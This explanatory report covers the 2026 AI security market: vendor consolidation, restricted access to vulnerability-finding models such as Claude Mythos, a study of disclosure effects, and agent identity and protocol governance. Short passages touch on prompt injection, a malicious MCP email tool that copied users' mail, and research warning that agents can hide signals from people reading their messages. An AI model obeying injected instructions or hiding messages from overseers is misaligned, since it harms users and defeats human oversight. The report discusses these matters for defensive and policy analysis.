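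In 2026 several companies moved to acquire identity security firms. Interviewed for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole cites Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's purchase of Apono and Check Point's move to acquire Cyata. Each deal adds control over the identities of agents and machines to a larger platform. Software Strategies Blog also cites the data security company Cyera's purchase of Oasis Security.

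Care expects platforms to absorb tools that scan models, list the components of AI systems or check their settings. He says stand-alone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time" because gateways and the model providers' own safeguards will take it over. He thinks the product that survives will be one that decides what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while the agent is running. He compares this to fraud detection, which became a separate market once banks could combine many signals and decide on each payment as it happened.

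Gartner also expects large vendors to buy start-ups. It expects the large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which build on systems their customers already have, while start-ups crowd into application security and controls on how staff use AI. Large vendors can also move quickly into a start-up's market. According to Software Strategies Blog, the start-up Runlayer raised $11 million in November 2025 to secure MCP, and by March 2026 Cisco had built controls for MCP into an existing product.

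Absorption by large vendors does not solve the lemons problem, because a CISO who cannot judge a filter alone will find it no easier to judge one that comes with 20 other functions. But a large vendor has more reputation to lose, and it can see attacks on thousands of customers. If it blocks an attack on one customer, it can then update the others, though only companies that pay the vendor share in that protection.

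Investors are betting that some start-ups will stay independent or sell for a high price. Six of them raised $790 million in 11 weeks of 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. That is more than a quarter of what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in the whole year. More than half of the $790 million went to Cyera, which also sells other kinds of data protection. The SiliconANGLE column *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) called the agentic security start-ups at that summer's Black Hat conference "overfunded".

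Past returns do not suggest that security is an unusually good investment. Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, used funding data from 2010 to 2022 and found returns about as high as those in earlier studies of private equity generally. They had to estimate many of the valuations. Privacy companies had the lowest expected return, 9.7% a year, compared with 67% for AI companies. This may be partly because privacy products largely protect people other than the buyer, but a single category is weak evidence for this.

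### AI developers as security vendors

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these vendors and also create demand for their products. When the developers release models that are better at hacking, companies have more reason to spend on defence, and the developers can then sell the models' hacking capabilities to defenders. PYMNTS's *Frontier AI Threats Drive Companies to Boost Security Budgets* reports an IBM finding that more organisations planned to raise security spending after learning what frontier models could do. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), based on a survey of 302 security chiefs, names AI and growing compliance requirements as the reasons security spending keeps exceeding projections.

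OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that looks for flaws in code, in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. In March 2026 it agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which finds flaws and suggests fixes, in February 2026. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written after initial free credits. At those prices, a search that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $3,125, not counting the work of checking and fixing what it found.

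Investors first saw these products as a threat to established vendors. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 8% and Okta's by about 9% on the day Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, though neither company mainly sells that kind of product. CrowdStrike detects attacks on computers, and Okta manages logins. Investors may have feared what Anthropic would sell next, but a one-day fall can also reflect other news.

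The fear had faded by October, when Zhang and Colby wrote that the market values of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had risen sharply during 2026, which they attributed to the growing number of systems that need protection. *Greater AI spend not expected to kill cyber budgets* reports that the 30 technology chiefs in a survey by the investment bank Jefferies considered code security and threat intelligence most exposed to competition from AI developers, and identity, network and device security less exposed. Investors had not made this distinction in the February sell-off.

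AI developers also limit what others can charge for simple tools. Frankly Speaking's *How large cybersecurity companies fail*, an opinion piece, argues that a product now has to be more useful than what a technical manager could build in an afternoon with Claude Code or Codex. That should hurt vendors whose products only satisfied an auditor. It could also make the lemons problem worse, since a CISO may be no better at judging a home-made filter than a purchased one.

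A developer that sells both an agent and its protection has conflicting incentives. It could leave some resistance to prompt injection out of the basic model and charge extra for it. Competition between developers discourages this, and if Care is right that their built-in safeguards will replace separate filters, customers will get the protection as part of the model. Developers can also argue that attackers would soon get similar skills from rival or open models, so selling to defenders first reduces the harm. This is a reason to give defenders early access, but it doesn't require developers to pay for damage their models help to cause.

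### Whether vendors exaggerate the threat

Everyone who sells security gains when buyers are afraid, so the best check on their claims comes from an organisation that does not sell it. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

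The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. This evidence contradicts vendors' claims that AI has made existing defences obsolete, but not claims that attacks are increasing.

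The NCSC's evidence does not cover much of the market for securing AI. It describes attackers who use agents against ordinary computer systems, whereas Gartner's forecast is for products that protect a company's own AI. A vendor that quotes the NCSC's "marked rise" to sell the grocery chain a prompt filter is therefore using evidence about a different threat.

Vendors also have a good case, because a company that waited for proof of rising attacks in 2026 would have started preparing after the attackers did. Official warnings that year came before the evidence and proved right. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in software fixes. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's chief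 executive, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented increase on 3 November, still without evidence of such a rise. Three weeks later the NCSC announced that attacks had risen.

Old weaknesses can also justify a larger budget if attackers find them more often. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, an operator that would lose £1 million in a break-in should spend nothing extra if the chance of a break-in is 10%, but about £124,000 if it is 50%. Following good practice has also become more work. Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A CISO whose team can install only a fraction of such fixes in time may well need a product that ranks or installs them.

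The NCSC strengthened its warning on 1 December, when *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in AI had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a network with no deliberately planted flaw. Yet the NCSC still advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes faster. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* also says that the NCSC wants familiar measures done sooner, even though fromIT sells security services.

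The case for products that defend a network entirely on their own is weaker. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. A better first step for the grocery chain might be to find an old, unused server and switch it off, which would take a few hours of staff time and earn vendors nothing.

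## Who may use the strongest vulnerability-finding models

The grocery chain can switch off an old server, but only the people who maintain Windows or its web browser can repair flaws in them, and somebody has to find those flaws first. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding flaws, and the companies that built the best ones chose who could use them. Their choices affect the security of ordinary software, including the systems AI agents run on. Software makers pay for most of the repairs, AI developers have subsidised much of the searching, and whoever installs the fixes gets the protection.

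### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

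Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It gave the model to 11 partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. All of them could use the model only for defensive work on their own or open-source software.

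Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. At its later price for the model, the full amount would pay for 32,000 searches, each with 100 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value if it charges more than it spends to run the model, which it probably does. It also gave cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

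### How access widened, and Europe's wait

IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

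Ten days later the US government overrode the company's choices by ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public version that blocks most hacking work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners kept access to it. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

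In August Anthropic let more people use Mythos 5 to find flaws without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have it scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of direct access for security professionals who pass its checks, and said it would move the Glasswing partners into one of them.

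The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer than most for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the early testers, but Anthropic did not offer ENISA access until about the beginning of June. The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure and, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, on how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European bodies used it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) described ENISA as cut off by the American order, but Punto Informatico's *Accesso a Claude Mythos consentito a tutti, ma non all'UE* says the parties had never finalised its access, which fits better with the unfinished talks that month.

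ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic first announced the model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it. Thirty members of the European Parliament had called for access to Mythos in May, but the European Commission has not said whether the pressure helped. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1.

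### Did access make software safer?

Some firms had Mythos Preview and others could not get it, so economists can compare the two groups. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them using vulnerability disclosures, the public notices of software flaws. Most disclosures carry a date and a standard identifier called a CVE. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

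The study's 13 treated firms are the 11 named partners, Anthropic and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could join. They did have Chinese AI models, but these were weaker. On a US government test of how well models write working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 and China's GLM-5.2 scored 21. The study therefore measures what Mythos adds beyond other AI tools, not the effect of having AI at all.

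The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth rates. Suppose a treated firm goes from 20 published flaws a month to 60, while a Chinese firm goes from 4 to 6. The treated firm's count tripled, but half as much again would have been normal growth, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling. Mosk does this for all the firms together with the equation

*log(1 + N) = a + m + βG*

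*N* is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, *a* is a constant for each firm, and *m* is a constant for each month. *G* is 1 for a treated firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the effect of access. The data run from six months before the launch to six months after.

Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since *e* to the power 0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they would have if their counts had grown at the Chinese firms' rate, or about 36 extra per firm each month. High-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose to about two and a half times their expected number. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, left the result unchanged, but those firms had published only ten flaws between them.

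Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, which might have pulled ahead of Chinese firms without its help. Mosk finds no sign that they were doing so before 2026, and repeating the analysis with the launch set a year earlier shows no effect. But Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, a strong public model that Anthropic released in February. When Mosk accounts for Opus separately, the increase attributed to Mythos is about 63%. This may understate the effect, because some partners were already using Mythos in March and Mosk attributes that month's increase to Opus.

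A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, including security vendors, chipmakers and banks. The increase is about 40% and only weakly significant. Mosk has to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have been among the 150 organisations that gained access in June. That leaves two months to observe an effect that grew over time. Some of the 26 could also have been among the 40 unnamed organisations that had the model from the start, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

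Records of who found each flaw show that staff at the average treated firm went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, which is the best evidence that the model worked. But reports from outsiders also tripled, and they account for more of the rise than the firms' own finds. Most came from people who had no credited finds in 2024. These outsiders never had Mythos, so it cannot directly explain their reports. Some of the 120% rise probably reflects newcomers using ordinary AI tools to search famous products.

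### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Disclosures are also an imperfect measure of discovery, since a firm must check a flaw and decide to publish it. The extra disclosures do not seem to be old reports that firms had held back. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

The treated firms also took no longer to repair flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users did not have the model, and they still took a median of one day to pass on a fix.

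These figures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and published. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while the 13 treated firms published about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. This comparison is rough because the two counts cover different organisations, but it supports Anthropic's view that checking and repair have become the bottleneck.

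Users then have to install the fix, and Mosk does not observe whether they do. Suppose 1,000 companies run a program with a hidden flaw. Attackers have a 2% chance of finding it on their own this year, and if they do, they will break into all 1,000, so the expected number of victims is 20. If the vendor publishes a fix, 800 companies install it at once and 200 do not. Publication also shows attackers where to look, which raises the chance of an attack on the remaining companies to, say, 5%. The expected number of victims falls to 10, but the risk to each of the 200 slow companies rises from 2% to 5%. If publication raised that risk above 10%, the expected number of victims would be higher than without the fix.

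### What attackers did

Mosk uses two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one from the American government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public.

| Attacks using the treated firms' flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
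| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds, from 1.4% | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two thirds, from 1.9% |
| Share that were zero-days | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases | No significant change |

The last row suggests that the apparent large success in the first three rows reflects a rise in published flaws rather than a drop in attacks. If a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two, the share is 2%. If the firm then finds and publishes 100 more that nobody was attacking, the share drops to 1%, but its customers suffer the same two attacks. Mosk reads the results this way and calls the decline in the shares suggestive.

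Mosk finds no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws. This is still useful to know, because they could have used every new disclosure as instructions for an attack. In the main period, attackers used only 59 of the treated firms' flaws and eight of the Chinese firms' within three months of publication. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks on the treated firms' products, though Mosk can rule out a doubling. Any reduction in zero-days would also take time to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's attacks before April.

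### Bug bounty hunters move elsewhere

Large vendors pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. These outsiders did not get access to Mythos Preview, and they now had to compete with vendors' staff who did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and grouped them by whose code they had worked on that year.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the treated firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than they otherwise would have, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were as likely as before to report something in any given month, so they moved to other vendors' code rather than leaving the market.

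The move was smaller than the percentages make it sound, because most bounty hunters find very few flaws. For the 981 who had done over half their work on the treated firms' code, the drop amounts to about one flaw each every two years. This group's reports to the treated firms had already begun to decline gradually during 2025, so Mythos may not have caused the whole drop.

Mosk counts flaws and does not measure bounty payments. Someone who makes two $2,000 reports to smaller vendors instead of one $10,000 report to a large one counts as more productive but earns $6,000 less. Mosk takes recent changes in bounty prices as a sign that the work now pays less, but the study cannot show how much less.

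A software flaw can suddenly lose its value to the people who found it if someone else gets it fixed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox then withdrew. The withdrawals suggest that all five had been relying on that flaw. If so, outsiders already knew about it, and a criminal could have known too. The fix would then have taken away the contestants' chance at a prize and protected Firefox's users from a real danger.

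### Who gained and who paid

Mosk's results settle only part of the incidence, because a count of published flaws leaves out wages, bounties and sales.

| Party | What the evidence shows | What one can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Treated firms | Many more flaws published, with no slower repairs | Fewer breaches later; more staff time on checking and repair |
| Their users | No sign of more attacks | Safer if they install fixes quickly, and possibly less safe if they do not |
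| Other vendors | More reports from bounty hunters who moved | Safer products, larger bounty bills |
| Bounty hunters | Fewer finds in treated firms' code and more elsewhere | Less money per find |
| Open-source maintainers | Cash and credits from AI developers | More reports to check, often without pay |
| Excluded countries | Chinese firms published about a fifth more flaws, far less growth than at treated firms | More hidden flaws left in their products |
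| Anthropic | Spent cash and credits | Sales, legitimacy and influence over who is protected |

Access also affects competition between vendors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview at launch, and both compete with security vendors that Anthropic did not name as partners. They could check their products with a better tool and tell customers they had done so. This advantage shrank as Anthropic widened access, and Mosk does not measure it.

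For open-source maintainers, the form of the help matters as much as the amount. Anthropic gave $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash, and in August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits pay for the use of an AI model, which can search for vulnerabilities or draft a patch, but they cannot pay a volunteer to check whether the patch will break something. If checking and repair are the bottleneck, as Anthropic believes, more cash would probably help maintainers more than more credits.

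Credits suit Anthropic better because they cost it less than their face value and get partners used to its models, which the partners start paying for when the credits run out. The programme also gave Anthropic a standing with governments that few companies its age have. These benefits make the spending look more like an investment than a donation, though they don't make the protection worth less to those who receive it.

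Excluded countries still share in the benefits of these models, and the harm to them spreads to other countries. A Chinese company that runs Windows or Linux receives the same fixes as an American one. But a household in Europe may well own a Chinese router. Mosk finds that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers hijack in large numbers to build networks of infected devices. These networks can be used to attack anyone, so a flaw that a Chinese router maker misses can harm a hospital in Ohio.

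### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also restricts its strongest tools for this work. It gave its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected researchers under its Daybreak programme. IAPP reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its cyber model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same. The restrictions are not always OpenAI's own decision, since the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

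Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched on 22 June with the security consultancy Trail of Bits, focuses on the maintainers' shortage of time. The first projects included the programming languages Python and Go and the data-transfer tool cURL. Trail of Bits' engineers ask each project's maintainers what help they want, then search the code with OpenAI's models. One of the engineers' systems uses old, published flaws to find similar mistakes elsewhere, and other AI agents then try to reject each candidate as false or a duplicate.

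A human engineer then reproduces each surviving flaw, reassesses its severity and often writes the patch, before the maintainers hear about it. OpenAI says this step matters because its models still produce many false alarms. If a model reports 100 flaws, of which 20 are real, and each takes an hour to check, the false alarms take up 80 hours. The engineers, who have the time and training for this work, spend those hours instead of the maintainers.

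Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and sent the maintainers 64 proposed code changes and 51 other reports. The maintainers still had to read all of these, about six per project on average. These are the organisers' own figures, and nobody has yet compared the projects with similar ones that had no help, a comparison Mosk did make for Glasswing.

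The two programmes overlap, because Glasswing's partners also search open-source code. But Patch the Planet comes closer to providing a public good, because most of Glasswing's partners protect their own products, while everyone who uses cURL, including people in China and Russia, benefits from a fix to it. Patch the Planet is also much smaller, and the maintainers it helps depend on OpenAI's willingness to continue.

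### For and against restricting access

The case for restricted release is that software takes time to repair. Suppose a vendor's products contain 1,000 flaws that a strong model can find, and the vendor can fix 50 a month. If attackers get an equally good model on the same day, they can choose among nearly all 1,000. A six-month head start for the vendor would reduce that to 700, and a 12-month head start to 400. Fixing 100 a month for six months would also leave 400, so helping vendors make repairs faster can substitute for restricting the model longer.

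A head start of this kind does not last. In June Anthropic expected rivals to need six to 12 months to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and claimed that the model had overtaken Anthropic's. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that leading Chinese models perform about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. By the autumn criminals were already using cheap open models in attacks, though they still relied on familiar weaknesses.

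Each vendor has its own repair staff, so admitting many vendors quickly means more software gets fixed during the head start. But each new organisation is also another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. Anthropic's August arrangement, in which customers receive patches but cannot instruct the model, reduces that risk and so weakens the case for limiting access to a few organisations.

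The main objection is that a private company decides who gets access. Mosk compares Anthropic's restrictions to an export control because they distribute a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. The public did not choose the first partners, cannot see the full list and has no way to appeal. Europe's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months with a foreign company for a tool that the company's partners were already using. Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. It suggested in April that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for such projects.

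An independent body would still have to decide whether Chinese firms may use the models. Since 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to tell a government ministry about flaws in their products within two days. If Huawei or Tenda used Mythos to find 1,000 flaws, the Chinese government would learn of them long before most were fixed, and could use them for spying. That is a serious reason to withhold the model from those firms, but a weaker reason to leave their customers unprotected, because a Glasswing partner could search Tenda's routers itself and report the flaws, as independent researchers already do. The ministry would still learn of each flaw within two days, but Tenda could start fixing them.

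## Who controls agent identity, permissions and protocols

AI developers can choose who uses their strongest models, but once an agent is running, other companies decide which websites it can access and how it can pay. Their checks mainly protect the websites and tools the agent uses. The agent's operator usually pays for its credentials, the website pays to check them, and whoever runs the checks gains some power over both.

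### Six steps in one purchase

Suppose the grocery chain's agent wants to order 40,000 boxes from the box-maker's website for $20,000. It first has to show which company operates it. One method, Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps one key private and publishes the other at its web address. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. A signature is much harder to fake than the plain-text name that most bots give. But an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction still signs its requests correctly, so the signature cannot show that the agent is safe.

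The agent then has to prove that it has its principal's authority. Under OAuth, a common standard for permissions, a manager at the chain logs in through an identity provider such as Okta and approves a token, a temporary pass that might allow orders of up to $24,000 until Friday. If the manager gives the agent their password instead, the website cannot distinguish the agent from the manager, and the agent can do anything the manager can do there, including changing the delivery address.

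Next, the website decides whether to admit the agent. Many sites leave this decision to a security company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Once admitted, the agent uses MCP to request a rate from the freight server. It can then pay with a substitute card number that works only for that agent and up to a set amount. Each company keeps its own log, which may serve as evidence if something goes wrong.

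| Step | Who runs it | What they can charge for | What they can see | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's operator or a registry | Credentials | A registry may see where the agent uses them | A new or renewed credential |
| Authority | Identity provider | Each user or agent | Which services the agent logs in to | A login |
| Admission | Website or its security company | Filtering, and sometimes entry | Every page the agent requests | Entry |
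| Tool | Operator of the tool server | Each query, or a subscription | The query, such as a delivery address | An answer |
| Payment | Banks and card networks | A share of the sale | Buyer, seller and amount | The payment |
| Record | Each company, or a logging service | Storage and searches | Whatever goes into the log | Access to the log |

A company's power to block a sale has little to do with the fee it earns. On the $20,000 order, a 2% card fee would give the banks and card network $400. The company that filters the box-maker's traffic might earn less than a cent, but it could stop the sale just as easily.

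### Who governs MCP and A2A

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to tools. Connecting ten applications to 20 tools could take 200 separate connectors without a shared format, but takes only 30 with one, because each application and each tool needs just its own. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools with a description of each, the model picks one, and the software around the model sends the request. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company created A2A, saw the two protocols as signs of a new layer of the economy in which agents trade with one another.

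In June 2025, Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The fund is financed by membership fees, and the founding members in its most expensive tier were Anthropic, OpenAI, Block, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Top-tier members of such funds normally appoint one director each, while members in cheaper tiers share a few seats.

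The fund's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers, who could veto any change, came from Anthropic. A2A's technical committee began with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. IBM joined later. Anyone can propose a change to either protocol, but a grocery chain or a consumer group has no guaranteed vote.

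Giving MCP away made it safer for rivals to build on, because Anthropic could no longer change the terms alone. The transfer was probably not decisive for the largest rivals, since OpenAI had adopted MCP nine months earlier, in March 2025. The open licences also let anyone copy and alter a protocol, but an altered version is of little use if few tools support it.

MCP uses OAuth for permissions, and since June 2025 its rules have required each token to name the server it is for, so a malicious server cannot use the token elsewhere. But a developer can leave permissions out, and MCP's designers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. A2A relies on ordinary web encryption and logins, and lets operators sign their agents' cards. Neither protocol checks whether a tool's code is safe or whether its answers contain hidden instructions.

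The official registry of MCP servers confirms that a publisher controls the name it uses, but leaves code scanning to others. In September 2025, the month the registry opened, the security firm Koi reported on an unofficial email tool called postmark-mcp. Its first 15 versions worked properly, but the next one began copying users' emails to its developer. Checking the publisher's name would not have caught the change. Reading agents' messages may not be enough either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals in text that looks harmless even to someone who sees all of it.

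### Why a registry is hard to start and hard to leave

Signatures show that the same operator has returned, but not who that operator is. Reid and colleagues found that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no reason to do so for agents that people run on their own computers. Without a reliable identity, an agent that cheats can come back under another name, or use several names to recommend itself. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

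A registry that tied each agent to a person or company would make this harder, but it has a network effect, becoming more useful as more people join. Suppose 1,000 firms could join a registry for $500 a year, and each member gains $2 a year for every other member whose agents it can check. A firm has reason to join only if it expects more than 250 others to join, so the registry may never start even though all 1,000 firms would gain from a full one.

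If everyone does join, each firm gains $1,998 before the fee. The operator could then raise the fee to $1,900, and a firm that left by itself would still be worse off. A rival that charged $500 would need 300 members before another firm would gain by moving there. If moving also carried a $400 switching cost, because the firm had to replace its agents' credentials, the rival would need 500 members for the move to pay off in the first year. The operator would also be a chokepoint, because it could exclude a firm from trade with all the others.

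If the two registries accepted each other's credentials, a firm could move to the cheaper one without losing contact with anybody. It would save $1,000 in the first year, even after the switching cost. Mutual recognition therefore limits what a registry can charge, but it also requires each registry to rely on the other's checks.

Some organisation still has to get the first registry past 250 members. A company or charity could pay for the registry's early years, a large platform could admit only registered agents, or a government could make registration compulsory. Compulsory registration is the quickest option, but it creates a chokepoint from the first day.

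### How the web handled the same problem

The web already has a large identity system. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a web address, then signs a certificate that browsers accept. For most of the web's history, any one of dozens of authorities could issue a certificate for almost any site, which made this a case of weakest-link security. The makers of the main browsers, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, decide which authorities to trust.

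Browser makers have punished certificate authorities unevenly for security failures. In March 2011 an attacker obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, a large authority. Browser makers blocked the nine certificates but continued to trust Comodo. Later that year attackers obtained more than 500 false certificates from DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and somebody used one to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

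Symantec was much larger than DigiNotar. Google's engineers concluded in 2017 that Symantec had failed for years to supervise its certificates properly. They still withdrew trust in stages that lasted into late 2018, because an immediate ban would have broken a large share of secure websites. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor for $950 million and a stake in the buyer. The cases also differed in that DigiNotar had concealed its break-in, and its certificates had exposed people to real surveillance. Still, Symantec's slow removal suggests that a registry used by most agents would be hard to expel, however badly it behaved.

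Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where website owners can spot false certificates for their sites. A similar log for agents would help catch impostors, but it could also reveal business plans. If a grocery chain registered a new agent for buying in Poland, its competitors might learn of its plans there before its suppliers did.

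Reid and colleagues propose Let's Encrypt as a model for an authority that certifies agents, and credit it with making web encryption nearly universal. Companies and donors fund this non-profit, which has issued free certificates automatically since 2015. Browsers also helped by labelling unencrypted sites "not secure". An authority for agents would need funding and a similar push from websites. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that someone controls a web address, a test that a fraudster's shop can pass. An authority for agents would have to link each agent to a legally responsible person, which means checking documents and is therefore more expensive and harder to automate.

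Cancelling credentials is also difficult, because the issuer may have no way to reach everyone who might rely on them. Current decentralised systems mostly let credentials expire quickly, but Reid and colleagues say this works poorly for long-running agents.

### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a court order had kept the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of shoppers' Amazon accounts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that an appeals court overturned the order on 4 August because the assistant is a tool, so under the hacking law the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

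The software's design was important to this result. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the shopper's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The judges held that this exchange alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there might be treated differently. Developers may therefore prefer to run agents on users' computers for legal reasons, regardless of which design is more secure.

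Amazon had relied on a 2016 case against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the same appeals court held in that case that a platform could shut out a third party even when users had willingly shared their passwords. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The judges worried that this reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban would "impair consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand on 10 September.

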